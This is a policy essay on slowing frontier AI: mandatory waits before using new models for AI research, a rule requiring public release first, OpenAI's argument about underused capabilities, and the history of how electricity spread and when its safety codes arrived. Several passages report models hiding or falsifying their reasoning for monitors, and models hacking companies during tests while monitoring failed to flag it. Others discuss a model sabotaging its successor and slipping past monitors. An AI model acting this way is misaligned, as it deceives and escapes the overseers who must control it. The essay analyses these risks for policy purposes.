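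Other proposals are stricter. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes barring all internal use except safety testing during a waiting period. The period would begin when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, so that nobody could later swap in a different version. Training could continue, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer snapshots for testing and would let better methods accumulate, ready for use all at once. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months.

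| Proposal | Length of the wait | What the developer may not do with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Apply it to research aimed at making future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Use it to make future frontier models more capable |
| annawang's rule | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Use it internally for anything except safety testing |
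| AI Futures Project's rule | About 9 months | Use it to conduct or assist AI research and development, ideally with exceptions for safety work |

A waiting period would mean that the developer, like other institutions, adopts a new model after a delay. It would also give evaluators time to finish testing the model before the developer uses it to help build its successor.

Whether a mandatory wait before using a new model for AI research shortens the lag between internal and public access depends on the length of the wait. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the public got a comparable model 105 days later. With a 90-day wait from 24 February, staff could have used Mythos Preview to build its successors from 25 May, two weeks before the public release. With a nine-month wait, they could not have done so until late November. The AI Futures Project therefore expects its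 rule to reverse the usual order, so that the public would often have a model before the developer used it for AI research. Society could then start reacting to a model's abilities before the model had helped to produce the next one.

### How much time the proposals would gain

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI six Claude generations after rapid self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. He thinks even this is generous, because fewer than six generations may be enough and because he assumes no progress during the waits.

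A more general version of his sum shows how much the second assumption matters. With n generations, a wait of w days, and research that continues during the wait at a fraction f of its normal speed, the delay is

n × w × (1 − f).

Häggström sets f at zero, which assumes that no research happens during the wait. If human researchers and older models kept research going at half the usual speed, his figure of 84 days would fall to 42. The same calculation gives 360 to 540 days for Amodei's proposed law if no research happens during the wait, and 180 to 270 days if it continues at half speed. On fairly favourable assumptions, then, the law could gain about the year Amodei wants, but Anthropic's own experiment could not.

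In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project reports lower figures from the group's forecasting model. They are for the delay to two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
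| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait applies to every small improvement, which makes the law look better than it should, since Amodei would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might stay below that threshold by improving its models in many small steps. The rule on LessWrong addresses this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small steps add up.

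Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continued during the pause, so the company can start the later run with better methods.

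Both may be right. A company can lose much of its lead in a six-week delay that hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive. That is a reason to prefer rules that bind every company, since each would lose less of its lead for the same delay. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day experiment, partly because it gives Anthropic practice.

### The case for a pause and an international agreement

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. The US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks a slowdown in America alone is unlikely to be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very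 hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it.

The AI Futures Project gives an example that shows why it considers a domestic slowdown insufficient. In the example, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of AI permanently taking over, and strict US regulation could lower this to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. The numbers are illustrative, but anyone who finds them even roughly plausible will regard a few months' delay as a start at best.

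Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His argument depends most on the claim about safety, which he supports less well than the other two. As Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei mostly asserts that careful work can make AI safe enough. But Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement. Progress on alignment during even a short slowdown would be some evidence about whether Amodei or Lifland is closer to the truth.

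Besides the nine-month rule, the AI Futures Project has other proposals for the period before any treaty. One would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Apart from slowing development, this could make existing models cheaper and easier to get, which would shorten the adoption lag. The group once called limits based on each company's assessed risk the ideal. By December Lifland preferred caps on computing for the time being, while Amodei saw more promise in blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

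### Rival states

The most common objection to any slowdown is that China would catch up. Fortune (2026) described this as a long-held belief when it reported on the July letter, and noted that some experts favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on both sides. Amodei shares the worry, but argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can protect it by keeping advanced chips out of China.

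The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones to some extent. Chinese developers train their models on the answers of stronger US models, a method called distillation, and may also steal algorithms or weights. If US models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. This is a reasonable point, but slower US progress would only partly solve the problem, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

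The September essay promises an extra year or two without sacrificing the US lead. If that lead is shorter than a year, the promise depends on chip controls lengthening it or on China slowing down as well. Amodei has called for international coordination since September, though Lifland notes that he mentions it only sparingly in November. The US and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but much more limited than having inspectors check each other's data centres.

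### Forgone benefits

A slowdown could also lead to deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, some patients will die waiting for cures that a slowdown has delayed.

He replies that pacing does not halt training and that progress will still seem fast. Existing models would also remain in use, and most organisations are far from using all that these models can do. In medicine, regulation also limits progress. Amodei's June essay says that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants regulators to accept AI-based evidence where it proves reliable. Such reforms could save more time than a 90-day wait would lose. This reply works for the delays Amodei proposes, but less well for a pause of many years, which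 would be justified only if the danger is about as great as Lifland believes.

### Enforcement

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. Karpf also doubts that Amodei's moral concerns and commercial interests can be aligned, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. In the longer *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all.

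The November essay answers part of this objection by calling for laws and for a government able to block training. It also proposes that complying with those laws should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to set stricter rules. Until Congress acts, though, the public has only the companies' promises. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many people in the industry think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

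Häggström rejects that excuse. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do, and he faults Amodei for being willing to adopt the 60 to 90 days only if others do too. The obvious reply is that less careful companies would take the lead. Its strength depends on how many competitors are close behind and on whether a company that stopped would persuade governments to restrain the rest.

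Even with penalties, inspectors would have to decide what counts as forbidden research, and the same model may both fix ordinary software faults and improve training methods. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference by examining what the model does, and it also favours protecting whistleblowers. A government could also abuse the power to block models. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent this, while the AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing applies equally to every company, which makes it harder for officials to punish one they dislike. Lifland accepts that regulators will have to make disputed judgements, but prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

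### What institutions could do with the time

A wait of fourteen days is long enough for a developer and its embedded evaluators to run tests they have already prepared, but much too short for anything like METR's review of Anthropic's July risk judgement, which appeared after sixteen weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give outside evaluators a better chance if they had access from the first day. Legislators would gain little directly from either wait, since even five months is short for Congress. They would gain more from creating the agency that Amodei describes, because it could lengthen the wait later without a new law.

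Recent history gives some reason to doubt that time alone would be enough. More than three years passed between the open letter of 2023 and the one of July 2026, and the signatories of the second still wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace development. Governments may act faster now that the dangers are more concrete, but a fixed waiting period would end whether or not the necessary work had been done.

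A limit tied to results would avoid this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses such a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. This would give them a strong commercial reason to do the safety work quickly. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within a limit on loss alone and still make its models much more capable. Someone independent would also have to judge whether a company had reached the milestone, because a company waiting to train its next model would have an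 incentive to say it had.

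## The view that the strongest models should be released and used more widely

Any rule that ties progress to safety needs somebody outside the company to check the safety work. Dwarkesh Patel wants the public to take part in that check, and proposed in December 2026 that no company should use a model to build its successor until ordinary people have been able to use that model for at least 90 days. OpenAI has argued separately since January that people and countries use only a fraction of what existing models can do, and should use more.

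Patel's rule deals with the internal-to-public lag. It only requires that outsiders can get the model, so it could work even if few organisations changed how they operate. OpenAI's proposals deal with the capability overhang and would make no difference to a model that only staff can use. The main risk of release is that it helps attackers, while the main risk of wider use is that it exposes people to flawed tools.

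### The 90-day rule and a simpler version

Patel's rule would amend Amodei's waiting period so that time counts only while the public can use the model. A company would not have to release every model it trains, and it could take time to make a model honest and build safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks. It might even release a version that refuses to do advanced machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to improve their own models during the wait. A safeguarded version would count as a release. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable had also been available to the public.

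About a week earlier, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* had suggested a simpler rule, that developers may use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Brinton was responding to METR data in which Anthropic's internal models scored about five points higher than its public ones on the company's own capability index. The rule has no waiting period after release, and Brinton does not think it would slow development enough by itself. The rule is attractive because it is clear, would cost the companies little revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

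Anthropic's release dates show how much the two rules differ. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview in its research until 9 June, when Fable 5 went on sale. Under Patel's, it would have had to wait until 7 September, or until 26 September if the days when Anthropic had suspended Fable did not count.

Under either rule, Anthropic would probably have released the model sooner. Patel wants companies to have that incentive, but a company in a hurry to start the clock also has a reason to spend less time on safeguards, so somebody would need to check the safeguards before release. A law would also have to define "release", or a company could comply by selling a few subscriptions at a very high price.

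### Patel's argument for the rule

Patel argues that if a company considers its best model too dangerous for the public, because a determined user could eventually talk it into helping with a bioweapon, then the model's safeguards are also too weak for it to be building other AI systems. He compares the company to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. Inside the data centre, the model could corrupt the data used to train later models, or leave weaknesses in the isolated environments meant to contain them. Its successor would be able to do everything the current model can do, and more.

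He concludes that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. So requiring release should add no safety work that the company didn't already need to do.

In Patel's view, release would also let developers learn about alignment from public use and let the public and governments see how capable AI had become. It would give the leading company less opportunity to concentrate power by keeping the best model to itself.

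Patel thinks that without such a rule, the gap between internal and public models will grow. Preparing a model for customers takes effort that a company could spend on its next model. If new models start to replace office workers, each release may also provoke the public and the government, while internal research attracts less attention. The leading company can also expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models. Patel cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes this passage with approval.

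This reasoning applies best to a company with a long lead. A developer whose rivals are only a few months behind will lose customers if it stops releasing its best models, and in 2026 the leading companies were still releasing new models every few months. Patel forecasts what would happen if one of them gained a long lead.

### Misuse by strangers and misbehaviour by the model

The subset claim conflates misuse, in which a person gets a model to help with something harmful, with misbehaviour, in which a model does harm that neither its developer nor its user wanted. A Google DeepMind framework, described by a speaker on a Lawfare podcast, also separates misuse from accidents. According to Amodei, the safeguards around a model determine whether criminals can misuse it, while keeping control of it depends on how carefully people train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold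 it back when something seems wrong.

If a model does exactly what its user asks, its developer could give it to a few hundred vetted researchers with little fear of a bioweapon, because presumably none of them wants to make one. Among millions of strangers a few might, and the model would obey them too. Before releasing it, the developer therefore needs a filter that works against people who will try thousands of different prompts. Internal use by the researchers doesn't require this safety work, so the subset claim is false as Patel states it.

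His own example is more persuasive. He says that monitors too weak to catch a model helping with a bioweapon cannot be trusted to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model. If a person can get past a monitor by rewording a request, a very capable model probably could too. This is a serious problem for a developer that relies on monitors to restrain a model it does not trust. It would matter less if the developer could show that the model would not try to cause harm. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

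Whether a company should use a model that it withholds from the public depends on the reason for withholding it. If the company is withholding the model because it cannot control it, it should not use the model to build a successor. A company worried only about misuse by criminals may reasonably let its staff use the model, provided it can also stop the weights from being stolen.

Developers have sometimes used weaker safeguards on the models they run internally than on those they release. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said at a briefing that internal models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*, Fortune). Anthropic has said that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that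 hosts AI models, during a test with safeguards deliberately left off, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing.

Testers have a sensible reason to switch safeguards off, which is to find out what the model can do without them. Still, the incidents support Patel's view that a model can be dangerous before any stranger has used it. They also show a limit of his rule, because all of these models were being tested, and a company would still have to run such tests before release.

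### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Some people inside the companies oppose release for reasons beyond misuse. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer think the strongest internal models can be sold safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

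An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The people Mills spoke to are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and outsiders cannot check what they describe. But if they are right, their evidence is a poor argument for internal-only use. They are worried about control, and a model that its developer cannot control is dangerous even if it is only used internally. Anthropic accepts this part of Patel's argument in its reply but does not endorse his rule. OpenAI's reply, as Mills reports it, covers only releases.

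Other people distrust all such warnings. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus complains that Anthropic first presented Mythos as too dangerous for the public, then added some guardrails and sold it. He compares this to OpenAI's 2019 announcement that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. A company can gain publicity by calling its product dangerous, but that explains less well the warnings of employees who talk to a reporter anonymously and fear that their own executives will put profits first.

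### What people could learn from a release

Large numbers of users are good at finding rare faults. If a fault appears in a fraction p of uses, the chance that it appears at least once in m uses is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a fault appears once in a million uses, a company that runs 100,000 tests has about a 10% chance of triggering it. Ten million uses by the public would almost certainly trigger it, though somebody would still have to notice the fault and report it.

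The calculation works only if the fault can appear in public use. Patel would let companies release a version that refuses to do advanced machine-learning research, the work the developer wants the model to do next. Customers could then use the model for 90 days without learning whether it would sabotage that work. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious damage would also get through the 90 days. Patel's essay largely persuaded AdamYedidia, who is nevertheless unconvinced that a public release without incident would be strong evidence that a model can safely build its successor.

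The rule would do more to improve the timing of tests. If companies had to release a model before using it for AI research, their pre-release tests would also come before one of its most dangerous internal uses. This would partly address METR's complaint about developers' safety policies.

The public can learn about internal models without being able to use them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and people could understand that the model was powerful without having access to it. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence about risk, because safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they cannot examine. Embedded evaluators could inspect training records that customers never see.

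Published evidence and embedded evaluators look more useful than release for judging whether a model can safely be used to build its successor. Release is probably better at getting people's attention. A legislator may not read a long risk assessment, but will notice when a model can do half of their office's work.

### Gradual release as a way for society to learn

The older argument for public release is that it lets society adapt to AI in small steps. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) recalls that the first ChatGPT could answer only simple questions, yet the company was shocked by how quickly people adopted it and by the uses they invented. If even the developer could not predict that adoption and those uses, private testing would not have revealed them.

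In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation in Asterisk, Narayanan applied the same idea to defence, arguing that if weak models spread first, people can develop defences that improve as the models do. Ajeya Cotra replied that he was assuming defenders would have the advantage as long as they kept improving their defences. If attackers gain more from each new model than defenders do, gradual release leaves society worse off even though it gives plenty of warning.

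Since then, faster progress has added another difficulty. Gradual release works when each model is only a little stronger than the last and people have time to adjust to it. When progress speeds up, a company that keeps releasing models at the same interval makes a larger jump in capability each time. It can keep the jumps small by releasing more often, but then people have less time to learn from each model. Slower development would ease both problems, and Patel supports both release and Amodei's waiting period.

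Some releases are also impossible to undo. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that in a few years people will easily defeat the safeguards of today's models, while dangerous knowledge about biology will be just as dangerous as it is now. This is most worrying for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Amodei has argued that developers cannot revoke access to such models or update their safeguards after release. Supporters of open models see this as an advantage, because no single company can decide who uses them.

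Patel's rule requires only that people can use a model, so a developer can follow it while keeping the model on its own computers. A hosted release like this is easier to stop than an open one, but not completely reversible. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for every customer within three days of launching it. However, it could not have recalled what users had already learned from the model, and rivals can train their own systems on its answers.

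### OpenAI's case for closing the capability overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) attributes the overhang, the unused capabilities of models that people can already use, to a lack of agency as well as access. Access means being able to get the tools, and agency means having the ability and the incentive to use them in real work. A law firm whose staff all have accounts but use them only to reword emails has access but very little agency.

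OpenAI measures how deeply people use ChatGPT by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. It found that, among people on the same $20-a-month plan, heavy users (the 95th percentile) used about seven times as many as the typical user. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers, in which people who used more of ChatGPT's advanced features reported saving more time.

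These comparisons show that people use ChatGPT differently, but they do not quite show that most people use it too little. Somebody who wants a recipe, for example, does not need much reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is imperfect and does not capture the most that its tools can do. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises the company for equating heavy use of reasoning with productivity. The survey has a similar weakness, because the workers who saved the most time may simply have had jobs that suit AI.

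Heise also notes that greater use would primarily benefit OpenAI, and that the company's report does not discuss this. The report promotes one of the company's own programmes, OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments partnerships in education, health, cybersecurity and other fields. The programme's head, the former British finance minister George Osborne, makes the same case in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), warning that countries which use AI less may fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also described the mismatch between powerful tools and shallow use. In its plans for the European Union, OpenAI calls the overhang Europe's "primary challenge".

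OpenAI may be right that its customers underuse its products, but it has little reason to ask which tasks people should keep doing themselves, or whether a rival's cheaper model would work just as well for them.

OpenAI's case is mostly economic and bears on safety indirectly. People who use strong models regularly can better judge what an attacker or an employer could do with them. Regular use also makes sudden adoption after a long delay less likely. Both benefits come from learning how the models behave, which takes some use but not necessarily the most intensive.

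### More use can mean more errors

OpenAI wants people to move from asking questions to delegating tasks. This exposes people to more mistakes unless they also get better at catching them. If an office triples the work it gives to AI, while the model's error rate stays the same and staff still catch nine errors in ten, three times as many errors will get through. Staff would have to catch 29 in 30 to keep that number from rising. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people may also check its work less carefully.

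Two of the success stories in OpenAI's January report show why it matters who checks the model's answers. A Dutch doctor has ChatGPT draft replies to patients, then reviews and personalises each one, and she knows enough medicine to notice a bad answer. A Belgian cancer patient used it to interpret his laboratory results and understand his treatment options when his doctors gave him inconsistent guidance. He says his quality of life would be much lower without it. He still needed a prescription for the extra treatment he sought, but a patient is much less likely than a doctor to notice when the model has misread a result.

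By August OpenAI was giving this problem more attention. *From assistance to execution* (2026) acknowledges that access alone may not be enough, and advises companies to combine agents with clear permissions, governance and human review. The same research found that early-career employees use ChatGPT more than executives do, and that use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, was growing much faster in legal work than in engineering. OpenAI treats both findings as opportunities. They could also mean that use is growing fastest where errors are hardest to catch, since junior staff have had less time to learn to recognize mistakes, and lawyers can't test a contract by running it the way engineers test a program.

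How much an organisation learns from using AI also depends on whether its staff review the AI's work. Staff who check an agent's work find out which tasks it does badly and can stop giving it those tasks. If they pass the work on unread, they may use AI far more without learning more about its faults.

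## How electricity and computers spread, and when their safety rules arrived

With electricity and computers, there was also a gap like the one OpenAI describes between what a technology can do and what people do with it. Factories could buy reliable electric motors from 1885, yet steam drove most American factory machinery until about the First World War. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society, partly because of this history. The dates of the safety rules are just as relevant, because they show whether people had protections before they came to depend on the technology.

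Economists call electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because they spread to most sectors, keep improving and make it easier to invent other things. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) point out in *General Purpose Technologies* that most technologies do all three to some extent, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree.

### Why factories electrified slowly

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another order. Fire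 could spread between floors through the holes that the belts ran through.

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Early adopters usually replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the existing shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. The switch could be worthwhile if the power came cheaply from a distant waterfall, or if the factory was small, since small steam engines wasted a lot of coal. A large factory with a good engine had much less to gain.

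During the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric did this at its works in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors served perhaps 40 workshops. Staff could stop one group while the others kept running. This "group drive" typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so these savings came to less than 1% of the product's cost.

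The big gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel overhead, lamps and skylights could go where the belts had been, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer had to hold up the shafts. Engineers at a meeting in 1901 heard that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts, and probably from the more successful factories, but a gain even half as large would have mattered far more than the savings on coal.

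But to get it, an owner had to redesign the factory. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the unprofitability of replacing factories that still worked. An owner whose building and steam engine were still sound would have had to write off both. People building new factories had nothing to write off, and Devine found that electricity companies had more success with them.

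Toolmakers and power companies also had to change. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. Factories generated most of their own electricity until the 1910s, when power companies grew quickly and their prices fell. Engineers also disagreed about which arrangement was best, and one at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926. A shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

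Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) gives the full horsepower figures. Steam supplied around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1900. Electric motors supplied 4.8% in 1899, 53.1% in 1919 and 78.4% in 1929. If their share rose steadily between 1909 and 1919, it passed half in about 1918.

The economist Paul David made this delay well known in 1990 by comparing it with the slow gains from computers. He and Wright later described the gains from electricity as large but late. For about three decades, American manufacturers had increased their output relative to the labour and capital they used by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 the increase was more than 5% a year, and almost every branch of manufacturing shared in the improvement.

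David and Wright think electricity was only one cause of this. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a new reason to get more out of each worker. The 1920s were also a good time to invest in new buildings. Factories might have been redesigned sooner if labour had become expensive sooner, or later if the economy had been weak, which weakens any rule of thumb that a general-purpose technology takes about forty years to deliver its benefits.

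### How computers compare

A comparison between electricity and computers depends heavily on the starting date chosen for each. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of a technology to when it reaches a 1% share in the median industry. That gives 1894 for electricity, close to the opening of the Niagara Falls power station, and 1971 for information technology, the year of Intel's first microprocessor.

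Earlier starting dates are just as defensible. Edison's Pearl Street power station in New York was running by 1882, and a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. Electric motors took about 24 years to reach half of factory capacity if we count from 1894, but 36 if we count from 1882. Anyone who says that AI is spreading faster or slower than electricity did has also chosen starting dates, and that choice can determine the answer.

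Jovanovic and Rousseau conclude that computers spread through American industry more slowly than electricity had. Adoption of electricity stopped accelerating in about 1905, 11 years after its start date, while adoption of computers kept accelerating until about 1997, 26 years after theirs. Computers also spread less evenly. By 1975, computers and software made up more than 5% of the capital in six of the 62 industries studied, but some others did not adopt them substantially until after 1985.

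Electricity and personal computers spread through homes at about the same speed. Nearly 70% of American households had electricity in 1929, 35 years after the start date, and personal computers were following a similar curve when Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote. They found this puzzling because computers had become cheaper so much faster. Relative to other consumer prices, the price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century, while the price of computing power fell by a factor of about 10,000 in four decades.

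They suggest two explanations. Electricity companies had trouble reaching rural areas, whereas the main obstacle to owning a computer was probably learning to use it, which a lower price does not make easier. People may also have put off buying a computer because next year's would be better and cheaper.

The same reasoning might apply to AI models that developers replace every few months. A company that expects a much better model by the summer may put off redesigning its work around the current one. Customers who rent a model have less reason to wait, because they can switch to the next one without buying new equipment. But they may still have to repeat their tests, retrain staff and change their procedures, and those costs resemble the factory owner's problem more than the subscription price does.

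### Newer technologies have reached countries sooner

Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, they report that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies arrived faster. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this line of work for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* They found an average of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries.

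Economists also use the term "adoption lag", but they measure it from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, not to its everyday use in an organisation. A country could have its first power station decades before most of its factories changed their layout.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag across countries, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning | 1779 | 117 |
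| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

In Fink and colleagues' estimates, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, or about two thirds over a century. Solar power and electric vehicles are clear exceptions. Both stayed expensive for a long time, and an electric car needs somewhere to charge. Most of the short lags at the bottom of the table are for digital technologies that could use existing equipment. AI models are similar in one respect, since people can use them through phones and computers they already own.

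The trend is probably real, but the newest figures exaggerate it. The 4G estimate counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. A technology invented in 2009 also cannot yet show a lag of 40 years, because the slowest countries have not adopted it yet. The paper's summary gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented since 2000, but its estimates for the only two in the sample are 7 and 2 years. All these figures come from fitting a curve to each country's data, and only 57% of the fits were plausible and precise enough to use.

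When a technology arrives in a country is a poor guide to how much people use it. On average, developing economies used these technologies about half as intensively as rich ones did. For most of the past two centuries, this gap was wider for newer technologies, even though they arrived sooner. Mobile networks are the exception, though here too the data measure coverage rather than use.

### When the electrical rules arrived

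Electric lighting started fires almost immediately. In a May 1881 letter, Thomas Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, a textbook that quotes the letter, counts at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of that year. Despite Edison's assurance, the New York insurers issued five rules for installers in 1881, one of which called for wires that could carry 50% more current than the lamps needed.

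The first American electrical safety rules appeared at about the same time as the first large power station. The national association of fire insurers adopted them in 1882, and Boston's insurers published a similar set a month later, according to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*.

Getting everyone to follow the same rules took much longer. In 1890 insurers and electrical companies set up a joint bureau, which wrote a national code. After that, the bureau's president never called another meeting, and the electrical companies lost their say in later changes. By 1895 the country had five conflicting codes. William Merrill, an engineer who worked with the insurers, had founded a testing laboratory in 1894, which became Underwriters Laboratories.

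Insurers, engineers, architects, manufacturers and power companies tried again in New York in March 1896, at the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules. C. H. Wilmerding, who spoke for the electric light companies, told the delegates, "We cannot make a rule today that will last for twenty years." He proposed a standing committee that could change the rules as needed. But he also wanted the rules to change less often, because power companies kept having to throw out stock that no longer complied. Regulators of any fast-moving technology face the same trade-off between keeping rules current and keeping them stable.

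Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* recounts that the organisers sent a draft of the code to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment before it came out in 1897. Many of the rules in the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* allow for human error. Installers had to treat every wire as if it were bare, however good its insulation. Wires to a motor had to be able to carry at least 50% more current than the motor's rating, because somebody would inevitably overload the motor. Power stations had to keep a competent man on duty, test their circuits and save the results for inspectors. Inspectors could waive some requirements in writing where they were impractical.

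| Year | Motors' share of capacity for driving factory machinery | Safety measures of the preceding ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | Insurers' rules in New York (1881) and nationally (1882) |
| 1899 | 4.8% | Underwriters Laboratories (1894), National Electrical Code (1897) |
| 1909 | 24.7% | Revisions of the code |
| 1919 | 53.1% | Federal safety code (1914–15) |
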